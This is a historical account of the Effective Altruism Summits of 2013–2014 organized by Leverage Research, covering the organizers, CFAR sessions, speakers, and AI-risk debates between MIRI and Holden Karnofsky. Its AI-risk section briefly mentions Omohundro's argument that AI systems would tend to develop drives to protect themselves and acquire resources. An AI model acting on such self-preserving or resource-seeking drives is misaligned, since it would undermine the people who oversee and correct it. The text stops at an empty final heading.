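# The Effective Altruism Summits of 2013 and 2014 and the people who organized them

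## Who organized the summits

Leverage Research, a small nonprofit under Geoff Anders, ran both Effective Altruism Summits, which took place in the San Francisco Bay Area in the summer of 2013 and in August 2014. The summits were for people in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Some of them worked on global poverty, others on animal welfare or the risk that advanced artificial intelligence might pose to humanity. In 2015 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that began in Oxford, took over the series and renamed it EA Global.

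The first summit lasted a week, from 30 June to 6 July 2013 according to *Timeline of effective altruism*, an online chronology. The start date fits The Life You Can Save's blog post about the first day, *Effective Altruism Summit*, which places the introductions on a Sunday, as 30 June was. In 2014 there were two events, a week-long Retreat for a smaller group and a weekend conference that took over the name Summit. Ben Landau-Taylor's announcement on the discussion site LessWrong, *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014), gives 27 July–1 August for the Retreat and 2–3 August for the Summit. A copy on the EA Forum, in a thread headed *Why is there an application?* (2014), puts the Retreat after the Summit, on 4–9 August. The LessWrong dates are probably right, since Anders also recalled in 2021 that the Retreat came first.

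### The separate groups

Before the first summit, effective altruism organizations had two centres. *San Francisco* (2013), a notice for a talk held two days before the summit opened, lists GiveWell, CFAR, MIRI and Leverage in the Bay Area, and 80,000 Hours and others in Oxford.

In Oxford, Giving What We Can asked its members to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours gave career advice to people who wanted to do good through their work. CEA began as the umbrella organization for both. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a University of Oxford research institute that has since closed, studied existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. In the Bay Area, GiveWell evaluated charities and recommended the few it thought best, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on risk from advanced AI, and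 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught reasoning skills in workshops. The Life You Can Save, which grew out of a book by the philosopher Peter Singer, and Effective Animal Activism, later renamed Animal Charity Evaluators, were part of the same loose network.

These groups had heard of each other but had little contact, partly because they were far apart. A companion notice for the talk, also headed *San Francisco* (2013), advertised a short visit by Holly Morgan, then managing director of The Life You Can Save, who would explain the English groups to a Bay Area audience. This suggests that someone thought the audience needed an introduction to them. The groups also had hardly any common place to talk online. According to *Timeline of effective altruism*, the first blog for the movement as a whole went up around 25 June 2013, and only invited people could write on it. The groups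 also worked on very different things. Someone comparing the cost of health programmes in poor countries had no obvious professional reason to contact someone worried about future machines.

In a livestreamed conversation with Anders in October 2021, Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's leaders, recalled that people knew it was good to be cooperative, but "we didn't have that much actual flesh on our cooperation." She warned that fifty other people would tell the history in fifty other ways.

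### Leverage Research

Anders founded Leverage in 2011. He had already devised Connection Theory, a model of the mind and of how a person's beliefs fit together. His staff used it to map individuals' beliefs and to develop introspective exercises for overcoming mental blocks. The larger hope was to create a feedback loop in which people who understood themselves better would improve themselves and then become better at understanding people.

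The 2013 summit took place during what Leverage Research (2023), in its own history of the period, calls a phase of exploration, which ran from January 2011 to June 2014 and in which it treated no topic as off limits. It looked at artificial general intelligence as a research subject but dropped it as too risky. In June 2014, weeks before the second summit, it turned down the offer of a $10 million venture fund so that it could concentrate on training people with its psychological methods.

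Leverage was never large. It says it peaked at 45 people, sometime after May 2015, and that its work from 2011 to mid-2019 took about 140 person-years in total. It reported spending $2.02 million for 2012–16, or about $400,000 a year, and an associated body, the Institute for Philosophical Research, spent another $310,000. Together, these sums fit within the $3.8 million that Leverage Research reports for all its nonprofits over eight and a half years. That total excludes the for-profit companies that grew out of the project, which funded themselves.

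The investor Peter Thiel was a major donor to Leverage for several years and reportedly still was in 2021 or 2022. He also gave to MIRI, and he spoke at both summits. His donations to Leverage do not show that he funded the summits, because Leverage had many other expenses to pay for.

### Earlier attempts to bring the groups together

Anders had tried to bring organizations together before the summits. He said that at first he simply wanted to merge them. He applied to be research director at MIRI when Leverage was still tiny, and Salamon, who was close to MIRI, remembered him trying to get hired there. He also said he suggested to William MacAskill, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, that Leverage and Giving What We Can might merge, in what he thought was 2012. Anders recalled that MacAskill answered with something like "Yeah, good idea," and then nothing happened. The only source for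 this conversation is Anders's recollection nine years later, and he said he was not sure what MacAskill's attitude had been.

Anders thought every group would gain from the growth of any one of them, even though Giving What We Can raised money for poverty charities and Leverage charted people's beliefs. He reasoned that a very large Giving What We Can would attract people who turned out to care about animals, AI, or Leverage's kind of research.

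The High Impact Network, or THINK, was the more concrete attempt. Leverage set it up in 2012 as a network of local and student groups, and Anders hoped that CFAR, The Life You Can Save, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and Leverage would all work on it together. "And that didn't end up working," he said in 2021. "But then the EA Summit did." THINK lasted at least until the 2013 Summit. Eight organizations introduced themselves on the first day, and THINK and Leverage were among them, so the hosts had two of the eight places.

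Salamon recalls that, for the Summit, "Geoff or Leverage or somebody" proposed that everyone spend a week in a house together. Anders, sitting across from her, agreed.

People at Leverage have given two different explanations of why it organized the summits. Anders said that from 2012 to 2014 Leverage put a lot of effort into getting the separate groups to collaborate. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who ran CEA in 2018 and joined Leverage the year after, gave a less flattering explanation when she wrote on Leverage's behalf in 2019. She said Leverage wanted the movement to grow fast and thought other groups' worries about branding and growing too quickly were overblown. Its leaders decided that the other organizations would not give movement-building enough priority, so they went ahead on their own, running conferences and allying with people who also favoured growth. She thought they should have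 kept talking to the other groups first.

Both accounts can be true, since Leverage could have invited everybody to an event it had decided on alone. But Hesketh-Rowe's version deserves more weight than a retrospective usually gets, because she was admitting a fault on her own employer's part. Her version also helps to explain why, according to Anders, the main people at CEA were invited in 2013 but, as far as he remembered, did not come.

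Recruitment may have been a further motive. Leverage Research says it searched many communities for staff in those years, and effective altruism was one of the communities it hired from. Anders wrote in 2018 that Leverage "definitely" recruited at EA events, though he thought most effective altruists would do better to work elsewhere. In these accounts, neither Leverage nor Anders says that it started the summits to recruit, but a week in a house with several dozen idealistic and analytical people would have been a good opportunity to do so.

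### The people who did the work

Anders is the best documented of the organizers. He spoke as someone who had helped draw up the 2013 guest list. He said the organizers tried to balance invitations among people interested in different parts of effective altruism, kept a spreadsheet to do so, and flew in several guests from Britain.

Landau-Taylor announced the 2014 events in March of that year and invited applications. He wrote "we" throughout the post without saying who that included. A follow-up that summer, *Effective Altruism Summit is One Month Away* (2014), refers back to "Ben's post" and gives a shared email address for questions.

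The organizer planning the first EA Global for EA Outreach, the CEA project that created the conference, mentioned two more people. He told prospective supporters that he was regularly consulting "Nevin and Cathleen" and benefiting from their experience. He was answering someone who had pointed out that the earlier summits took a fairly large push to organize. He didn't give surnames for Nevin and Cathleen, so what follows is inference.

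"Nevin" is very likely Nevin Freeman. CoinDesk's *Nevin Freeman* (2023), a speaker biography, lists him as a co-founder of Paradigm Academy, which Hesketh-Rowe calls Leverage's sister company, and videos of the 2013 Summit are on a YouTube account whose name is a respelling of "Nevin." The biography does not mention the summits, so his exact job at them is unknown. "Cathleen" is probably the Leverage staff member who publishes under her first name and wrote *In defense of attempting hard things*, a long essay about her years there. One commenter who knew her work credited her with "a really giant pile of ops and maintenance tasks" at Leverage. Running a conference involves similar work, which suggests she is the right person, but the comment does not show which parts of the summits she ran.

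The list is short for two events of this size, partly because of Leverage's habits. Leverage kept some of its research partly secret from April 2012, and Leverage Research now counts among its mistakes documentation so uneven that important facts about its history are hard to reconstruct.

### Whether Leverage had co-sponsors

Most accounts name Leverage alone as the organizer. One later account says that several organizations sponsored the 2013 and 2014 summits, with Leverage as the primary sponsor, but does not name the others.

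The account written closest to the event suggests that Leverage was the sole organizer, at least in 2013. Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, wrote *Four focus areas of effective altruism* a week after the first summit. He listed eight organizations that had attended or given presentations, including MIRI, but thanked only one: "My thanks to Leverage Research for organizing and hosting the event!" As head of MIRI, he would have known if it had been a sponsor. Leverage also provided the house where the guests slept and met, which covered the largest cost of a week-long event.

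It is less clear who organized the 2014 Summit, because Leverage kept its name in the background. Landau-Taylor did not mention Leverage in the announcement, and the follow-up lists it last among nine organizations whose people would attend, including GiveWell and FHI. *Effective Altruism Summit*, an entry on Idealist, a site for nonprofit jobs and volunteering, presents the Summit as a separate nonprofit in Oakland, though such an entry does not prove that anyone incorporated it. A reader who had only these pages could reasonably have taken the Summit for a joint venture. The follow-up also includes the promise that "None of the organizations involved will profit from the event," but "involved" could mean anything from paying the bills to sending a speaker.

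Ticket sales may have reduced the need for sponsors. The organizers expected 175 people in Berkeley at $600 each, with full-price tickets helping to fund discounts for those who could not afford it. If everyone had paid full price, sales would have totaled $105,000, about a quarter of what Leverage spent in an average year. Actual revenue must have been lower, and the cost of the event is unknown.

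Other groups contributed in kind. CFAR, for instance, taught about half of one of its workshops at the 2013 Summit. The word "sponsor" in the later account may refer only to contributions like this. Until someone names a second organization that put in money, it is more accurate to say that Leverage organized the summits and others took part.

### Whether 2013 was the first EA conference

People often call the 2013 Summit the first effective altruism conference, sometimes adding "of any kind." When Anders listed Leverage's contributions in 2018, he more carefully called it "the first large EA conference." Hesketh-Rowe was even more careful, writing of "some of the first EA conferences."

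A forum commenter has argued that Giving What We Can's weekends away in Wales were effectively the first EA conferences and that they came before EA Global. But EA Global dates from 2015, so the weekends could have come before it and still have come after the 2013 Summit.

At least one weekend away seems to count as a small conference, since it had prepared talks by senior staff. In *Special projects at the Centre for Effective Altruism* (2014), Niel Bowerman summarized a talk he had just given with MacAskill and Owen Cotton-Barratt at CEA's own Weekend Away, a few weeks before the second Summit. If the Welsh weekends were similar, and one of them took place before July 2013, then "of any kind" is wrong.

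Anders's "large" doesn't quite fit either, since he remembered the event as about 60 people in one house. The 2013 Summit drew a wider range of people than the weekends away, which belonged to one organization or closely related ones. Muehlhauser was pleased to see "all major strands of the effective altruism movement gathered in one place." In the same 2018 list, Anders called the 2014 Retreat the first week-long retreat for EA leaders, although the 2013 Summit had also lasted a week, with leaders present, and Landau-Taylor had advertised the Retreat as similar to it.

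## How the 2013 and 2014 events were run

Holly Morgan blogged from the 2013 Summit for her employer, The Life You Can Save, and her posts are the fullest account of the week. She wrote them quickly and on very little sleep. They are incomplete because she slept through the opening sessions on the Tuesday and everything on the final day.

### The week in one house

When the Summit opened on Sunday 30 June, Morgan was sharing a house with 75 other people. She appreciated that the hosts had a second house down the road for sleeping. She gave the location only as the San Francisco Bay Area. *Timeline of effective altruism* cites the event's web page, whose title includes "San Francisco", but that may be shorthand for the region.

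The first day began with icebreakers, and then eight organizations introduced themselves: Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, The Life You Can Save, Effective Animal Activism, THINK, CFAR, MIRI and Leverage. Morgan says many other organizations were present. GiveWell was one of them, according to Muehlhauser's *Four focus areas of effective altruism*.

The organizers had tried to balance the invitations by cause, but the guests' backgrounds may have been less varied. Morgan kept meeting people who had found effective altruism through LessWrong, the main website of the "rationality" movement, whose members study and try to correct for biases in human thinking.

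Peter Singer spoke by Skype that evening about building a movement, and Morgan took three lessons from the talk. The first concerned his best-known argument, that if you would ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in a pond, you should also give up some money to save a child far away. Morgan's lesson was that the argument needs only one charity that works, so the common reply that aid often fails does not refute it. She thought GiveWell had shown well enough that the Against Malaria Foundation works. The other two lessons were to remember that newcomers do not think like you and to avoid infighting.

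Peter Thiel came in person on the Monday evening and, as Salamon remembered it, talked for several hours. According to Morgan's summary for The Life You Can Save, Thiel argued that the world now needs new technology ("from 0 to 1") more than it needs globalization ("from 1 to many"), by which he meant copying useful technology that already exists. Much of his audience worked on spreading existing technology. Paying for mosquito nets in poor countries is a clear example, so on Thiel's theory a good part of the movement was putting its money into the less valuable kind of work.

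Morgan asked Thiel the more basic question of why technological progress is good at all. She thought it probably was, but pointed out that it had also led to factory farming, in which more animals suffer than ever before. Thiel answered that moving resources from globalization to technology would be good for everyone, including people in the developing world. By her account, he only compared technology with globalization and did not address animal suffering.

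Morgan calls Tuesday one of the "effective altruism days," as opposed to the "rationality days." She missed the opening, which covered the movement's basic ideas: replaceability (if you turn down a job, someone else may do it nearly as well), multipliers (a dollar spent on fundraising may bring in several) and expected value (weighing each outcome by its probability). Later, Rob Wiblin, who went on to host the 80,000 Hours podcast, spoke about how to choose between causes. He asked the audience why it might be a mistake for 20% of effective altruists to work on that question, and had them vote on which risks were serious.

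Andrew Critch of CFAR also let his audience decide, in a session on assessing evidence. He offered three topics and divided the time according to a rough count of hands. Bayesian updating, the mathematical rule for revising beliefs given new evidence, got about 12 votes and half an hour. Arguments got about 6 votes and scientific evidence about 7, and each got 15 minutes. People could vote more than once, so at most about 25 of the 76 attendees voted. Either several sessions were running at once or many attendees were elsewhere.

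In her post about that day for The Life You Can Save, Morgan describes Nevin Freeman as the host who closed the session after Holden Karnofsky's talk about GiveWell, listing three ways the audience could help Karnofsky. Since Freeman hosted at least part of the Summit, he is an even likelier match for the "Nevin" whom the first EA Global's organizer consulted.

The evenings were more relaxed. The guests had drinks and sang on Tuesday, climbed a hill to watch Fourth of July fireworks on Wednesday, and built a fort out of mattresses on Thursday. By Morgan's numbering of the days, the fireworks were on July 3.

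### The CFAR sessions

CFAR had three of the seven days (Monday, Wednesday and Thursday). In a post for The Life You Can Save about days four and five, Morgan wrote that everyone attended 11 sessions.

Morgan gives the most detail about Comfort Zone Expansion, or CoZE (pronounced "cozy"), which aimed to make people less afraid of awkward encounters by having them seek some out. In an introductory session, each person picked tasks that suited them, played improvisation games to warm up, and heard stories from earlier outings. CFAR then took them to a shopping mall, where they split up. One man taught a stranger to play chess. Somebody persuaded ten people to form a massage train. Another man offered to scratch people's new phones so that they could stop worrying about the first scratch. Morgan talked to about ten strangers but never got as far as asking anyone to pledge money to charity, and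 salespeople persuaded her to spend $80, which she called "reverse CoZE."

The other two sessions she describes covered procrastination and forming habits. In the first, CFAR taught people to treat their future selves as colleagues and to postpone a task only if the future self would do it better. In the second, people practiced pairing a trigger with a response for about ten minutes, until the response became automatic.

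CFAR said the classes it taught at the Summit were selected from its usual workshops. A journalist attended one of those workshops in Berkeley that same July for the Harper's article *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (2015), and the classes there also covered habit training and delegating to future selves. Anders taught a class at the workshop on tracing goals back to their underlying motives, so the two organizations were lending each other teachers that summer.

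In a statement that CFAR published, Anders said the training was included because rationality was "an essential part of effective altruism" and many of CFAR's tools could each make a person at least 10% more effective. He said the whole movement would gain if every guest left with one new tool. If the figure is taken literally, a 10% gain for 76 people is equivalent to adding seven or eight people, which would be a good result for three days. But the 10% looks like a guess, and there was no follow-up that could have confirmed it.

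Morgan was delighted with the training ("CFAR is good. Like, really good."), and CFAR quoted her in its publicity. But one commenter on *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* who had been to CFAR thought it "a bit overrated" and asked how the Summit compared. Someone who had done a CFAR workshop before the 2013 Summit replied that they had enjoyed both for different reasons and were still very happy to have gone.

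### How many people came in 2013

Attendance figures differ. Morgan's count of 75 others makes 76 people including her. In 2021, Anders thought there had been 60, and Salamon said "like, 50 people or something."

Morgan's number is the most reliable of the three, because she wrote it down while she was living in the house. Salamon was openly unsure of her memory. She first said the event had lasted several days, then asked whether it was a week. She also wondered whether Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, had been there, but Anders thought he had not. The numbers may differ partly because they counted different people. Morgan may have included Leverage's staff, while Anders, who had worked on the invitations, may have been thinking of guests.

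### Two events in 2014

The organizers split the Summit into two events for 2014. The Retreat kept the form of the 2013 week, and the Summit became an ordinary conference. Landau-Taylor wrote in the announcement that the Summit had to be bigger because the movement had more people and more projects. The organizers hoped for 175 people, too many to fit in a house.

Applicants for both events answered written questions. When one asked how much effort the answers deserved, an organizer replied, "Space is limited, so we have to be pretty selective." Another was still waiting to hear after about six weeks. Yet a month before the Summit, the organizers were advertising for more people. *Effective Altruism Summit is One Month Away* said that the Retreat was full but the Summit still had places, especially for newcomers who did not yet work on effective altruism full-time. The early selectiveness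 probably affected the Retreat more than the Summit. By July, the Summit was open to nearly anyone who could pay or ask for a discount.

When a reader asked whether $600 was a lot for a ticket, another replied that most business and nonprofit summits cost more than $2,000. Even if that is true, the price would have been high for students and people who gave away much of their income, and the organizers seem to have known this, since they offered discounts.

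Berkeley is the most likely venue for the Summit, since the organizers gave it as the location to people who were about to book travel. The title of the event's web page again included San Francisco, and the Oakland address in the Idealist entry belongs to the organization and may not be the venue. The only information about the Retreat's venue is Anders's description of it as "a retreat place."

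The figure of 175 attendees was a forecast made while tickets were still on sale, and no final count has turned up. The organizers said the Summit would be the movement's largest gathering so far. This was a fairly safe prediction, since even half of 175 would have exceeded the previous year's 76.

The programme had talks and at least one panel. MIRI also held "office hours" at the events, when anyone could stop by with questions (MIRI 2014). Thiel, Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky are the only 2014 speakers known by name. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, both of MIRI, gave a total of four talks across the Retreat and the Summit.

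### Whether Thiel was the only keynote speaker

Thiel's part in the 2014 Summit came into dispute years later, after a critic of the movement wrote that he had given "the keynote address at an EA conference." In *Did Peter Thiel give "the keynote address at an EA conference"?*, DPiepgrass (2022) asked EA Forum readers what this referred to. One pointed to the 2013 Summit, and another, Ruby, added that Thiel had also given a talk in 2014. A third, Evan Gaensbauer, said that Thiel was one of several keynote speakers in 2013 but the only one in 2014.

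A commenter on the 2014 announcement confirms the 2013 part of this claim, also calling Karnofsky's talk that year a keynote. Gaensbauer gave no source for the 2014 part. *Timeline of effective altruism* and Ruby's comment say only that the speakers included Thiel. He was certainly not the only speaker, but he may have been the only one the organizers billed as a keynote, since conferences often have just one. Settling this would require a programme from the event.

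### The house compared with the Retreat

Salamon thought the 2013 week had worked. She said in 2021 that "we emerged all friends somehow," or at least feeling that they had something in common and that it was worth talking to each other. She remembered the groups' scepticism about one another being at a low point just after that week.

She liked the 2014 events too, but thought the Retreat was in some ways less good than the 2013 week "because it was spread out instead of being in one house." Anders agreed. Salamon acknowledged that this might have been necessary with more people.

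The explanation is plausible, because a charity evaluator and an AI researcher who stay in the same house and share a kitchen will talk even if nobody schedules it. But it rests on two leaders' memories, eight years after the first event and seven after the second, and one of them had hosted both events. They were also discussing why their organizations had since fallen out, which would have made the early days look warmer by comparison.

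Salamon and Anders's account of 2013 has some support from the time. In her last post for The Life You Can Save, Morgan listed optimism about the groups working together among her takeaways. Next on her list was the importance of good relationships within the movement, and she wanted to spend more effort on preventing conflicts between people, so she had either seen some friction that week or expected it. One 2013 guest recommended the next Summit "even more highly than donating the price of tickets to your favorite effective charity," which is strong praise among effective altruists. No comparable account from the time describes the 2014 Retreat, so the comparison between the two events rests on Salamon and Anders alone.

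If they are right that the 2013 event built more trust, the reason may be that many of the guests were meeting for the first time, rather than the house. By 2014 the leaders already knew each other and knew what they disagreed about. During the 2021 conversation, a viewer brought up a heated argument between Anders and Salamon at the 2014 Summit over dualism, the view that mind and matter are separate. Another viewer said the argument had given him nightmares and was a large part of why he distanced himself from Leverage.

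## AI risk at the summits

Salamon's main interest at the 2013 Summit was the danger from advanced AI, a subject on which she later called herself "very self-centered." The argument for taking this danger seriously started from a forecast that people would build artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, within 20 to 100 years. Many researchers had argued for this forecast, according to a literature review that Muehlhauser (2013) pointed MIRI's supporters to in *Greetings from the Executive Director*, a newsletter from the week after the Summit. MIRI thought artificial general intelligence might go on to improve itself until it was far more capable than any human.

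Nothing guaranteed that the machine's goals would match people's. In the standard example, a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, without malice. MIRI called a machine whose goals were good for humanity "Friendly AI" and was trying to work out the mathematics of building one. In one of its papers that summer, MIRI asked how a machine that rewrites itself could approve a successor and still keep its original goals.

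The case for funding AI risk research instead of mosquito nets was that, if humanity survives and spreads, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, so even a small cut in the risk of extinction could be worth more than anything a charity can do for people alive today. The case was weak on evidence, because nobody could check whether a paper on self-modifying machines had made extinction less likely, the way a donor could check whether nets reduced malaria.

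### Where AI stood among the causes

Muehlhauser's *Four focus areas of effective altruism* is the best guide to how the causes compared in July 2013. He listed four areas, roughly in order of how large and visible each seemed: poverty reduction, "meta" effective altruism (growing the movement and helping its members choose well), the far future, and animal suffering. AI came under the far future, along with other existential risks.

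Muehlhauser ran MIRI and had reason to promote its cause, so his ranking the far future third is good evidence that it was still a minority interest. He thought animal suffering drew even less interest, and he knew of only one organization devoted to it, Effective Animal Activism. He also included an objection from Karnofsky and the researcher Paul Christiano. They accepted, at least for argument's sake, that nearly all value might lie in the far future, but thought that work on nearer goals such as poverty might do more to secure it.

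The organizers seem to have known that the cause appealed more to some audiences than others. Landau-Taylor wrote in the 2014 announcement on LessWrong that rationality and existential risk reduction were part of the movement "more than ever," but that sentence was left out of the copy on the EA Forum.

### The talks in 2013

No record has turned up of what MIRI said in its first-day introduction, but its newsletter probably comes close. Muehlhauser wrote it within days of the introduction and presented MIRI as an effective altruism organization. He said MIRI was founded on the idea that Friendly AI might be an especially efficient way to do good, and that the world needed "more effective altruists, of all kinds." He also asked for donations, at a time when donors had promised to match up to $200,000 in gifts to MIRI.

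He said the Summit was held in Oakland, with "60+" people. A second speaker, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, gave the same location in *Effective Altruism Summit Talk* (2013). He spoke on 2 July about "Positive Intelligent Technologies." Omohundro was known for arguing that AI systems with very different goals would tend to develop the same drives, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. In his abstract, he promised to cover these "basic rational drives" and ways of "promoting the good and preventing the bad." The abstract was more optimistic than MIRI's usual pitch, giving equal weight to the hugely positive outcome and the unexpectedly negative one.

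That was the Tuesday, the day Karnofsky and Wiblin spoke. Morgan's post about the day for The Life You Can Save does not mention Omohundro, though she says she is leaving the content of the talks for others to describe. She does report Wiblin's remark that "the keys are unlikely to be under the lamppost" but that it can still make sense to start looking there. She does not connect it with AI, but it describes the choice facing her fellow guests rather well, since it was easier to see what would help with poverty than with AI.

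Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded work on existential risk, probably spoke by video. The evidence is Anders's remark in 2021 that "I think we beamed in Jaan and Singer for talks." Morgan confirms the part about Singer, which makes the part about Tallinn more believable. Tallinn's subject is unknown, though existential risk is the obvious guess.

Morgan described Karnofsky's talk as "about GiveWell." Wildeford's *List of Introductory EA Presentations* (2014) includes a video of a Summit keynote by Karnofsky among talks meant to introduce newcomers to the movement. This was likely the 2013 talk, and if so, it was probably a general one. Existential risk must have come up that week, in the talk or outside it, because Yudkowsky remembered hearing Karnofsky's views on it.

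### The conversation of January 2014

On 16 January 2014, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met with Karnofsky to find out what he thought about existential risk. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) is a 41-page edited transcript of the recording. Near the start, Yudkowsky said he had missed any lengthy statement Karnofsky might have made on the record about existential risk. Most of what Yudkowsky knew of Karnofsky's opinions came from the Summit.

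Yudkowsky had not learned enough there, and he doubted that he could state Karnofsky's position well enough to pass as someone who held it. Muehlhauser said that his own last guess at it had been wrong. Part of the trouble was that Karnofsky used the term "global catastrophic risks" for anything that could do unprecedented damage to the world, and Yudkowsky had only just realized that he should have been searching for that phrase. About half of GiveWell's brief first looks at new causes had been on such risks.

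Karnofsky thought it was a mistake to distinguish sharply between catastrophes and extinction. He drew a curve of human living standards on the whiteboard, flat for most of history and then rising steeply. He said the rise was recent and nobody fully understood it, so a disaster that knocked civilization off the curve might be about as frightening as one that killed everyone, because civilization might never get back on.

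Yudkowsky answered that a disaster with a 90% chance of permanently ending humanity's prospects is 90 times worse, in expectation, than one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the calculation but doubted that anyone could estimate such chances well enough to use it. For both bioterrorism and climate change, he drew a pie chart with a large slice for catastrophe and a sliver for extinction, and Yudkowsky did not dispute either chart.

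Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about AI. Yudkowsky expected both the worst disasters and the route to a good future to run through what he called "something weird happens," an event, such as self-improving AI, that does not grow out of present trends. He thought keeping the economy healthy would not prepare anyone for that. Karnofsky agreed that artificial general intelligence would probably be one of several big jumps ahead, but he doubted that anybody could plan for it in detail. He said people had a poor record of visualizing where history was going and a very good record of improving the future by simply doing good things. When Muehlhauser suggested that they might disagree about how much anyone can figure out about the future, Karnofsky replied, "Yeah, I think that's our main disagreement."

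Karnofsky's argument from the historical record seems weaker than he made it sound. Most of the good things people did in the past were done when no one could have destroyed civilization, so their success is weak evidence about a period when someone can. But he was right to press MIRI on its confidence. For example, according to the transcript, Muehlhauser mentioned a person who had donated to MIRI because of a rough calculation in a 2009 talk by Salamon, who no longer thought it was robust.

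Karnofsky also complained that when he criticized MIRI, its supporters would tell him that it deserved money if there was "even a chance" it was right. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a big enough imagined payoff justifies any action, however unlikely the payoff is. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser rejected that reasoning too. All three thought that neglect by other donors should count in a cause's favour.

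Yudkowsky and Karnofsky agreed more on practical matters than on theory. Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he funded work on bioterrorism, nanotechnology or AI. Karnofsky said it was less than the amount held by Good Ventures, the foundation that worked closely with GiveWell. He called existential risks "a great opportunity" with far too little funding. Yudkowsky did not think GiveWell should put everything into AI.

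The discussion continued by email with Nick Beckstead, a philosopher then at FHI. Beckstead (2014) posted highlights two weeks after the second Summit in *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He argued that the case for focusing on the very long term needed weaker moral assumptions than the January conversation had implied. For example, one could accept the case without believing that creating a life is as good as saving one. This removed one of Karnofsky's objections but not his doubt about prediction.

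### MIRI's part in 2014

MIRI had a much larger part in the 2014 events. MIRI (2014) lists two talks by Muehlhauser, "MIRI Intro" and "Steering the Future of AI," and two by Yudkowsky, "Why We're Doing It and What MIRI is Doing" and "Caring about Many Distant People in Strange Situations."

MIRI's staff also joined a panel and held office hours. The list does not show which talks were given at the Retreat and which at the Summit. This makes the talks' reach harder to judge, because only the Summit was meant to attract newcomers.

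The titles are weak evidence of what the talks covered, but two of them suggest introductions to MIRI and its reasons. "Caring about Many Distant People in Strange Situations" sounds like the moral half of the argument, that people count even if they live far away or far in the future. "Steering the Future of AI" must have been about influencing how AI develops. Yudkowsky's talk was the only one of the four without slides.

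Alongside the slides, MIRI directed readers in 2014 to its earlier essay *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism*. The essay argued for MIRI's central claim, that research on Friendly AI produces unusually high expected value for the money. Muehlhauser had described the essay in 2013 as a "bare-bones version" of the argument, published so that MIRI and others could elaborate on and criticize it.

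### Whether anyone from FHI spoke

Some later accounts list FHI among the organizations that supplied speakers. This is plausible because FHI had close ties to MIRI and CEA, but no available source names an FHI speaker at either summit.

The evidence for 2013 suggests that FHI did not take part. Muehlhauser's list of participating organizations omits it, and he is unlikely to have overlooked MIRI's closest academic ally. For 2014, *Effective Altruism Summit is One Month Away* lists FHI among the groups whose people would attend. However, the notice went out before the event, and attending would not mean that anyone from FHI spoke. Someone from FHI could have sat on the panel with MIRI, since the panel's other members are unknown.

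People may also have mixed up the events. The Future of Humanity Institute's *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2015) records a presentation at CEA in July 2013, the month of the first Summit. FHI's director, Nick Bostrom, and Beckstead both spoke at Good Done Right, an effective altruism conference in Oxford in July 2014, according to a page of recordings of the same name. The second Summit took place less than a month later. The claim about FHI speakers is unconfirmed until a programme or a video turns up.

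### Whether the 2013 Summit changed minds

Salamon said in 2021 that "a bunch of people got the AI risk thing" in 2013 after arriving sceptical. She named no one and said she wasn't sure how many there were. "Got" could mean that they came to agree or only that they understood the argument.

Some guests were probably convinced of AI risk during a week of shared meals with MIRI's staff. But many had come to effective altruism through LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded, so a good number must already have known the argument. Morgan, who came from the poverty side of the movement, ended her posts for The Life You Can Save with seven things she would take away from the week, none of them about AI.

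The wider movement did not shift towards AI soon afterwards. Global poverty was the most popular cause in the 2014 survey of effective altruists. One viewer of the 2021 conversation remembered the movement of those years as "primarily about global poverty things and high-standards of evidence." Neither point refutes Salamon, because even if half the people in the house had changed their minds, a few dozen people would barely have affected the results of a survey of the whole movement.

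Karnofsky is the best test because he was a well-known sceptic who attended and later changed his mind. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he listed the risks of advanced AI first. He gave the full account in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organization that grew out of GiveWell. He had known the argument about AI risk since 2007 and published a long critique of MIRI in 2012. Among other things, he thought MIRI ignored the possibility of building AI as a "tool" that gives people information and leaves them to act on it. He also assumed that if experts weren't worried, they had good reasons.

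He does not mention the Summit in his account of what changed. He starts with his move to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked in AI and found that their colleagues mostly hadn't thought about the problem. His team began looking into AI risk in January 2014, the same month as the conversation with MIRI. By June he suspected that the field was neglecting something important. The biggest change came later in 2014 with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which was received far better than he had expected, and a conference in early 2015 settled the question for him.

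This makes sense given Karnofsky's earlier objection. He was waiting to hear from AI researchers with no stake in MIRI, and few of the effective altruists at the Summit fit that description. The Summit may still have helped indirectly. Karnofsky wrote that as his opinion of the effective altruism community improved, he became more willing to believe that its members had thought their arguments through.

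## How the series passed to the Centre for Effective Altruism

CEA took on the Summit within about four months of the August 2014 event. Niel Bowerman had described the project that would later run a conference in *Effective altruism outreach plans*, but CEA had announced no plan for one at that point. He and MacAskill called the project EA Outreach and wanted it to grow and strengthen the movement. Most of the plan concerned MacAskill's forthcoming book, with a media campaign, a speaking tour and a website for readers who wanted to get involved.

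Bowerman thought of a movement in four stages: people hear about it, get involved, gain skills and contacts, and then either stay or burn out. He credited Leverage with some work on the last stage but thought there was much more to do. He also worried that nobody was looking after the movement's brand. He thought the movement might become too weird, for instance by caring only about AI, or too mainstream, with people thinking that giving 1% to Oxfam was enough.

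EA Outreach had three people at the start of 2015. The third was probably Kerry Vaughan, who worked at CEA from 2014 to 2019, according to *Kerry Vaughan*, a short biography on the movement's main website.

### The announcement of December 2014

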